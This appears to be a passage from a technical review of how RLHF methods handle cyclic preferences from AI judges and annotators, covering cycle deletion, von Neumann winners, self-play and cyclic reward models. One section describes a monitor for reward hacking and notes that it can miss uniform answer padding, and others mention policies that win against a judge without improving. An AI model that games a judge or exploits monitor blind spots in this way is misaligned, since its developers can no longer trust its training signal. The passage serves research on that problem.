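The variation between runs noted earlier could explain the gains on Arena-Hard. The gains on the first turn of MT-Bench are too large to explain that way, but deleting cycles probably accounts for only part of them. Another method in the study turned the judge's verdicts into Elo ratings without deleting any of them, and it scored 7.87 with the larger policy and 7.31 with the smaller. More than half of the improvement over averaging therefore didn't require removing cycles. The judge's low cycle rate also limits the effect of deletion, which changes nothing in a group without a cycle.

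A further comparison on Arena-Hard, which includes HodgeRank, gives a sense of how much chance affects the results. HodgeRank computes the least-squares scores described earlier in connection with Jiang and colleagues. Here the judge compares every pair and each verdict counts as 1, 0 or −1, so a response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. After rescaling, this is the same reward that averaging gives if a tie counts as half a win. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5% and averaging 51.6%. If two nearly identical methods can differ by 0.9 points, deletion's 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is no evidence that deletion helps.

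Reversing a randomly chosen verdict in each cycle gave 51.0%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues infer that discarding a doubtful verdict is safer than assuming its opposite. This advice is sensible, but the difference from averaging could again be due to chance.

### The noise assumption

The argument for deletion assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that each verdict is independently wrong with the same probability. Under these assumptions, a wrong verdict between responses far apart in the ranking tends to create many cycles, because it contradicts the correct verdicts about the responses between them. A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong.

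In simulations of this model with groups of 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts the method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. Of the deleted verdicts, 76% were wrong in groups of eight and 92% in groups of twelve.

Small groups provide much less information about which verdict is wrong. Suppose exactly one of the six verdicts in a group of four is wrong and creates a cycle. If it reverses the best and worst responses, deleting the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles always removes the error. If it reverses responses two places apart in the correct ranking, the result is a three-way cycle, and the method has to guess which of the three verdicts to delete. Averaged over the three possible errors, even an exact search deletes the incorrect verdict only 56% of the time.

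The measured cycle rate also suggests that most of the judge's errors do not fit the model of independent errors. With the prompt used for the main experiments, the judge was wrong on 14% of decisive verdicts where the better response was known. If every verdict had an independent 14% chance of error and there were no ties, about a third of groups of four would contain a cycle. The actual rate was 6.7%, which corresponds to an independent error rate of about 2%.

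Some of the remaining errors may be systematic, such as a preference for longer answers. The model excludes systematic errors by design. Others may be random but occur between responses of nearly equal quality, where reversing two neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking. Neither kind of error creates a cycle, so deleting cycles cannot remove them.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that error rates vary between comparisons and that judges weigh several attributes, which can produce real cycles. When a cycle is real, their method may delete valid preferences. This is a practical concern because independent noise could not explain some of the inconsistencies in the tests of AI judges described earlier.

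### Cleaning a judge's training data

Removing cycles from a judge's training data could prevent some cycles in its verdicts. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also draw verdicts as arrows. To locate cycles, they look for sets of responses in which following the arrows can lead from any response to every other. These sets can be large. In the earlier example, the single wrong verdict puts all four responses in one set. They then discard the verdicts that cause the cycles and fine-tune a judge on the rest.

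On AlpacaEval, judges trained on the filtered data showed a 13.8% reduction in non-transitivity. Their structural entropy, which measures how unclear their preferences are, fell by 0.088. These results do not show whether a policy trained against such a judge gives better answers.

REPAIR, the method introduced in *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), goes further than deletion by estimating a ranking from the noisy verdicts and generating new comparisons from it. For the four responses above, a correct ranking would yield all six correct verdicts, including A over D. An incorrect ranking would also yield a complete and consistent set, but the verdicts would repeat the ranking's mistakes, and these could not be detected from the new data alone.

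Liu, Guo and colleagues report that models trained this way became more consistent without agreeing less with people. The models also worked better inside sorting algorithms, which save comparisons by assuming transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, a sorting algorithm ranks A above C without comparing them, so when a judge's preferences contain cycles, the final ranking can depend on which pairs the algorithm compared.

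Their tests of existing models give some evidence that cycles come from noise. They measured transitivity as the percentage of five-item sets without a cycle, which would be 12% if each verdict were a coin flip. More transitive models tended to give the same verdict more often when asked the same question ten times.

Transitivity was a poor guide to accuracy, however. When Llama 3 8B judged the coherence of summaries, asking it to reason first cut the share of cycle-free sets from 91% to 65%, but its agreement with people barely changed (67.8% to 67.2%). For a DeepSeek model, asking for reasoning first lowered the share from 93% to 79% but raised agreement from 72.7% to 74.9%. Mistral 7B was among the most transitive models on this task, at 95%, yet swapping the order of two summaries changed its verdict 40% of the time. A judge that always chose the first summary would be perfectly transitive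 if every pair followed the order of one fixed list. Training a judge only to avoid cycles could therefore reward a bias toward the summary shown first.

### Combining several judges

PGED, another cycle-removal method, combines the verdicts of several AI judges before deleting any. Combining judges reduces random errors directly, whether or not they create cycles. If each verdict is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that three responses form a cycle is

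$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time produces a cycle in 21% of triples. The majority verdict of three such judges is right 78% of the time and produces a cycle in 17%. With nine judges, the figures are 90% and 9%. These gains require the judges to make different mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error they all share, such as overrating long answers.

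Combining judges can also create cycles, because the majority verdicts of three judges can form Condorcet's cycle even when each judge is consistent. Such a cycle comes from disagreement between the judges, and deleting one of its verdicts overrules the two judges who agreed on it.

### When people really disagree

The same thing happens with human annotators. Suppose 40% rank three responses A-B-C, 35% rank them B-C-A and 25% rank them C-A-B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Deleting the preference for C over A, which has the smallest majority, puts A first but overrides 60% of annotators. A majority holds each preference in such a cycle, so breaking the cycle always overrides most annotators on the deleted pair.

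Averaging does not settle the disagreement either. B has the highest average win rate, 55%, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. If averaging counts only which response wins each pair, all three responses tie. This at least avoids choosing between the groups without a basis in the verdicts.

Deleting verdicts from a dataset has more lasting effects than deleting them during training. A method that breaks ties at random during training, for each new group of responses, will overrule different people each time. But every judge trained on a filtered dataset is trained without the same verdicts.

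The human check in *ELSPR* is the best evidence on how much these omissions matter. Annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the kept data. The verdicts matched human judgments on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the kept data. The filter therefore mostly removed comparisons on which people had no shared preference and the verdicts were a poor guide to what people wanted. A developer who wants a judge to reflect common opinion loses little by discarding them.

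Annotators with firm but opposing preferences can show the same low agreement as annotators who are guessing. If half of them always prefer a blunt answer and the other half always prefer a gentle one, two annotators drawn at random will agree half the time, just as they would if everyone flipped a coin. The 34.4% figure could therefore reflect noise, opposing preferences or both. Yu and colleagues attribute the cycles largely to ambiguous, low-quality comparisons, but their agreement figures cannot rule out opposing preferences as the cause.

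Asking the same annotators again would distinguish the two cases. Annotators who choose at random repeat their answer half the time, while those with firm preferences nearly always repeat it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI judges, checking whether the same pattern of cycles recurs across many prompts before treating it as noise. A developer could then delete only the cycles that disappear on repetition.

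## Methods that keep the cycles and change the goal

These methods keep the cyclic verdicts, rather than deleting some to force a ranking, and change the training goal. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, because a best response may not exist.

### The von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, because in a game where two players each choose a response and the judge picks the winner, both have the same options and neither starts with an advantage. If one response beats all the others, the policy always gives it, but if every response loses to some other, the policy has to choose among several at random.

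For a cycle of three responses, the probabilities are easy to work out. Let m_AB be A's win rate over B minus one half, and define m_BC and m_CA in the same way. Then

$$p_A : p_B : p_C = m_{BC} : m_{CA} : m_{AB}$$

so each response's share depends on the contest between the other two. In the earlier example of a divided population, 65% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, so the von Neumann winner answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The table shows how often a challenger that always gives one response would win.

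| Challenger | Against A (50%) | Against B (20%) | Against C (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Always B | 35% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Always C | 60% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

A challenger that mixes the three also wins half the time, so the policy's exploitability is zero. The best single response, A, has an exploitability of 0.10 because C beats it 60% of the time.

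Unlike fitted scores, this mixture depends only on the win rates, not on how often annotators compared each pair. But a response's share of the mixture does not measure its quality. B has the highest average win rate of the three but the smallest share. If A improved so that a judge preferred it to B 75% of the time, A's share would fall from 50% to 42% and C's would rise from 30% to 42%. C gains because B, the only response that beats it, becomes a worse choice when A improves.

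### Finding it by self-play

Two policies trained against each other can find the mixture, but the training is often unstable and needs memory for both models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single policy can find it by playing against itself. Each answer's reward is its share of wins against the policy's other answers, as in the averaging method described earlier, but the update has to come from a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds wins almost as often as the best fixed response would have won against the same opponents.

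Against itself, a policy wins exactly half the time in every round. No fixed challenger could therefore have won much more than half its comparisons with the versions from all T rounds. Facing a randomly chosen version is the same as facing the average of them, π̄, so

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi' \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

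The total regret, Reg(T), is the number of extra wins the best fixed challenger would have collected. A no-regret algorithm ensures that Reg(T)/T shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee applies to the average of the policy's versions, not to the latest one. In the earlier 73% cycle, self-play moved from A to C to B and stayed just as exploitable, but a policy that picked one of those three versions at random for each prompt would have an exploitability of zero. SPPO, the self-play method described earlier, in effect measures the KL penalty against the latest version. Chen and colleagues found that the equal mixture is unstable in this case at any KL weight.

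A developer could store all the versions, which takes a lot of storage for large models, or use a method whose latest version converges. Pásztor and colleagues cite EGPO as a method that guarantees this. Swamy and colleagues created cycles in simulated control tasks by pooling groups with different preferences. In these tasks, self-play consistently found the mixture, while training on a reward model always settled on one behaviour.

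### Evaluators that can represent cycles

Self-play can respect a cycle only if the evaluator can represent it. A pairwise judge can, but it has to read every pair. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reads each response once and turns it into a vector, a list of 2k numbers. It then computes the log odds for any pair as

$$\ell_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\,\big(v_{i,2l}\,v_{j,2l-1} - v_{i,2l-1}\,v_{j,2l}\big)$$

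where the weights λ depend on the prompt. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign, so the order of presentation can't affect the verdict.

With k = 1, a weight of 1 and vectors of length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and the log odds that one response beats another are the sine of the angle between them. A response is favored over any other that is less than half a turn behind it. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a cycle, in which each beats the one behind it with log odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

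On one circle, no fourth response can beat all three responses in the cycle, because the three do not fit within half a turn. A second circle solves this by putting the three at the same point and the fourth a quarter-turn ahead. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that for any fixed number of circles, there is still some cycle that no other response can beat in full. The proof uses a cycle spread identically around every circle. This is a poor example, because the same cycle would fit on one circle and leave the others free. The limit applies only to cycles complicated enough to need every circle.

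The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which the same study introduced in May 2026, gives each response a separate score as well:

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c(v_i, v_j)$$

Here c is the General Preference Model's formula. In the one-circle example, c never exceeds 1, so a response that scores more than 1 above each of the others beats them all.

This resembles the split into scores and a cyclic component described earlier, but training does not keep the two parts separate. The vectors must average to zero for c to be purely cyclic. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of a single vector, so c also contributed to the ranking.

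The study first tested HRC on artificial preferences. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated on several qualities, it found three responses that beat each other in a cycle on different qualities and a fourth that beat them all. No single score per response can get more than five of those six pairs right. Accuracy rose to about 75% as the models learned which response was dominant, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response faster than a General Preference Model with two circles and finished with higher accuracy. A version of the General Preference Model with one circle failed to learn the cycle. HRC was designed for exactly this structure, so the test shows that it can learn the structure but doesn't show whether real preferences have it.

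The gains were small on RewardBench 2, where an evaluator mostly has to pick the correct response out of four. The table gives the average accuracy of the best version of each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| HRC | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains of 1.23 and 0.85 points are no larger than the differences that minor design changes produced. With the Llama model, a larger HRC averaged 71.25% after the requirement that vectors have length 1 was removed, which was higher than any complete version. The study highlights HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 102 prompts. On a set that size, HRC's lead over the best alternative would be one prompt for each base model.

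Policy training offers little evidence that the cyclic part of these evaluators helps. After three rounds of SPPO with the 8B evaluators, policies trained on HRC and on Bradley–Terry both scored 40.6% on AlpacaEval. With the weaker 2B evaluators, HRC scored higher, at 43.0% compared with 40.1%.

The best results, 41.9% and 44.8%, came from a schedule that starts with the scores and gradually brings in the cyclic part, which is the component that distinguishes HRC from an ordinary reward model. The cyclic part had no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the scores had more than their normal weight throughout. Schedules that emphasized the cyclic part early did worse than a constant weight.

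### Several criteria at once

When a judge checks several criteria separately, the order of play can matter. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy and B always beats A on style. A policy that has to commit to a mixture of A and B first can guarantee at most a 25% win rate on its worse criterion, by giving each answer half the time. If it saw the challenger and the weights on the criteria first, it could always get 50% by copying the challenger. The game therefore loses the symmetry that makes self-play work.

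PROSPER, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, gets around this by using a KL penalty to keep the challenger close to the starting model. The challenger's best reply then has a simple formula, so it doesn't have to be trained. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the policy does worst against this challenger. It then rewards answers for beating the starting model's answers on that criterion, with extra weight on the ones the policy usually loses to. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the updates are accurate enough, at least one version of the policy from the run comes close to the best achievable worst-case result. Unlike Swamy and colleagues' guarantee, this one doesn't require averaging the versions.

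They also measured how much splitting a judgment into criteria helps. On 100 prompts, separate verdicts on each checklist item contained fewer cycles than overall verdicts and more often produced a response that beat all the others. However, cycles and cases with no such winner still occurred, and both became common as the number of responses grew.

The comparison makes separate verdicts look better than they are, because the rates are averages over checklist items and each prompt has several items. If 10% of items had a cycle, independently of one another, a prompt with five items would have a 41% chance of containing at least one cycle.

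The restrained challenger seems to improve scores from AI judges. Replacing it with the starting model as a fixed opponent lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's results by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.2 on AlpacaEval. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the policy trained with PROSPER scored 69.5%, below both the one trained against the fixed opponent (73.8%) and the starting model (71.2%).

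### Answering second

A mixture gives different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider a drawback where users need consistency. Their alternative, Stackelberg learning, has two roles. A Leader answers first, and a Follower sees that answer and tries to beat it. Without a KL penalty, the Leader maximizes its win rate against the best possible reply:

$$\max_{y}\,\min_{y'}\,P(y \succ y')$$

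In the divided population, the best reply to A wins 60% of the time, the best reply to B wins 65%, and the best reply to C wins 75%. The Leader always answers A because its best reply wins least often. The Follower then answers C, and if the user asks again, it answers B.

This may suit users who can ask for another answer until they get one they like. The table compares three ways of answering by the chance that a random member of this population has seen their favourite response.

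| Method | After one answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann winner, independent draws | 35% | 55% | 69% |
| Leader, then Follower | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Von Neumann winner, no repeats | 35% | 67% | 100% |

The Follower's advantage over independent draws from the von Neumann winner disappears once those draws exclude repeats. With only three possible responses, most of the benefit comes from giving a different response. A Follower might do better when there are thousands of possible responses and avoiding repeats is not enough.

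In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the Leader's answers won 50.3% of comparisons against those of a policy trained to approximate a von Neumann winner. The Follower's answers beat the Leader's in 60.5% of comparisons. The same evaluator supplied the training rewards and judged these comparisons, so the results are stronger evidence of successful optimization than of better answers. When preferences are cyclic, the Follower can win at every step without improving the answer, as in the revision loops described earlier.

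A larger experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and outside tests. The Follower scored higher than the Leader on AlpacaEval (44.6% to 35.0%) but lower on IFEval (61.9% to 71.7%). The original model's IFEval score already dropped from 67.5% to 59.9% when it answered second, so training did not cause that gap. Users would still get second answers that an AI judge prefers but that follow instructions less reliably.

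### Watching for one-sided gains

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the General Preference Model's vectors to look for reward hacking during training. It treats each circle as a separate aspect of quality. For every prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and the method gives each answer an average score against the other seven on each circle. It rescales these scores to the same spread before adding them, so no aspect can dominate just because its numbers are larger.

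A monitor tracks the share of the variation between answers that comes from each circle. If the shares move too far from their starting values, a controller reduces the weight of the circles whose share has grown, raises the weight of those whose share has shrunk, and strengthens the KL penalty.

With an 8-billion-parameter evaluator and three circles, the trained policy scored 56.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% for a policy trained by similar reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its answers were also shorter. Turning off the controller lowered the score by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and by 8.7 after five. The method therefore seems to make long training runs safer, at least as measured by the benchmark's AI judge.

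Cycles probably explain little of this gain. With one circle, which is enough to represent a cycle, the policy scored only 44.2%. Most of the gain came from adding circles and balancing them. Several ordinary scores, one for each aspect of quality, might have worked as well, but Umer and colleagues did not test that. They also prove that their method can reject a policy that improves one aspect at the expense of the rest when a single score would accept it, but the proof assumes a single score that favours that policy. A score that added up the same aspects with the same weights would also reject it.

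The monitor can also miss padding, because it measures only differences between answers to the same prompt. It can detect padding when some answers are padded and others are not, but once every answer is padded, that variation disappears, and the controller might even increase the weight on length. The controller can also react to harmless changes. When Umer and colleagues set the threshold very low, the policy did worse than with no controller, because the corrections also suppressed real improvement.

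### The price of flexibility

An evaluator that can represent any pattern of preferences has more to learn from the same votes. Formenti and colleagues argue that this could make it easier to hack. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n votes on each pair, and assume that a single score per response really does explain the votes. One estimator learns each pair's win rate from that pair alone. The other averages each response's results into a score, so every estimate draws on many pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, no estimated win rate is off by more than

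$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{(pairs)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad\text{(scores)}$$

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. The table gives both for 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence.

| Estimator | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately | 19 points | 25 points |
| One score per response | 10 points | 4 points |

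The typical errors differ in the same way as the upper bounds, though a larger bound does not by itself mean larger errors. If all win rates are near one half, the standard error for a pair is √(K/2) times larger without scores, or about seven times larger with 100 responses.

The argument assumes that there are no cycles. When there are cycles, scores have an error that more votes cannot remove. In the symmetrical 73% cycle, they predict 50% for every pair, which is 23 points off. With many responses and win rates near one half, estimating each pair separately becomes more accurate than using scores once each pair has about 1/(4c²) votes, where c is the typical error of the best scores. That is about five votes if c is 23 points and 25 if c is 10 points. If c is two points, roughly what Xing's analysis implies for Chatbot Arena, it is about 625 votes, far more than developers normally collect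 on two responses to one prompt.

Real evaluators fall between these extremes. The General Preference Model learns a few numbers for each response instead of one for each pair, so what it learns from one comparison helps it predict others, and it should need fewer comparisons.

The danger also depends on the training goal. If a policy maximizes its win rate against an equal mix of all the responses, both estimators rank the responses identically, because the score is that average win rate. The extra errors matter when the opponent concentrates on a few responses, as can happen in self-play, because fewer errors cancel out. Noise can also create false cycles, and a von Neumann winner will then include responses whose only merit is beating one of the others.

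### Unbeatable but not good

If a judge prefers a confident wrong answer to every alternative, the von Neumann winner gives that answer every time. Self-play doesn't correct this error, and the S-SPPO experiments suggest it may also amplify a judge's overconfidence about nearly identical answers.

A comparison by Formenti and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained one policy to approximate a von Neumann winner under a fixed evaluator, and another only to avoid answers on which five evaluators disagreed. An outside AI judge preferred the second policy's answers 54.9% of the time over 500 prompts. The margin is only slightly larger than chance could explain, but the first policy should not have lost, because only it was trained to win.

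Even with an accurate judge, a mixture can be the wrong way to settle a disagreement. In the divided population, the von Neumann winner gives the second-largest group, 35% of annotators, its least favourite response half the time and its favourite only 20% of the time. That is better for the group than always answering A, but asking users what they want could serve all three groups. If the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes, there are no groups to serve, and the mixture only makes the quality of the answer random. Variety does little harm in poems, but two patients who ask the same question about a dose should not get different answers because of a judge's cyclic preferences.
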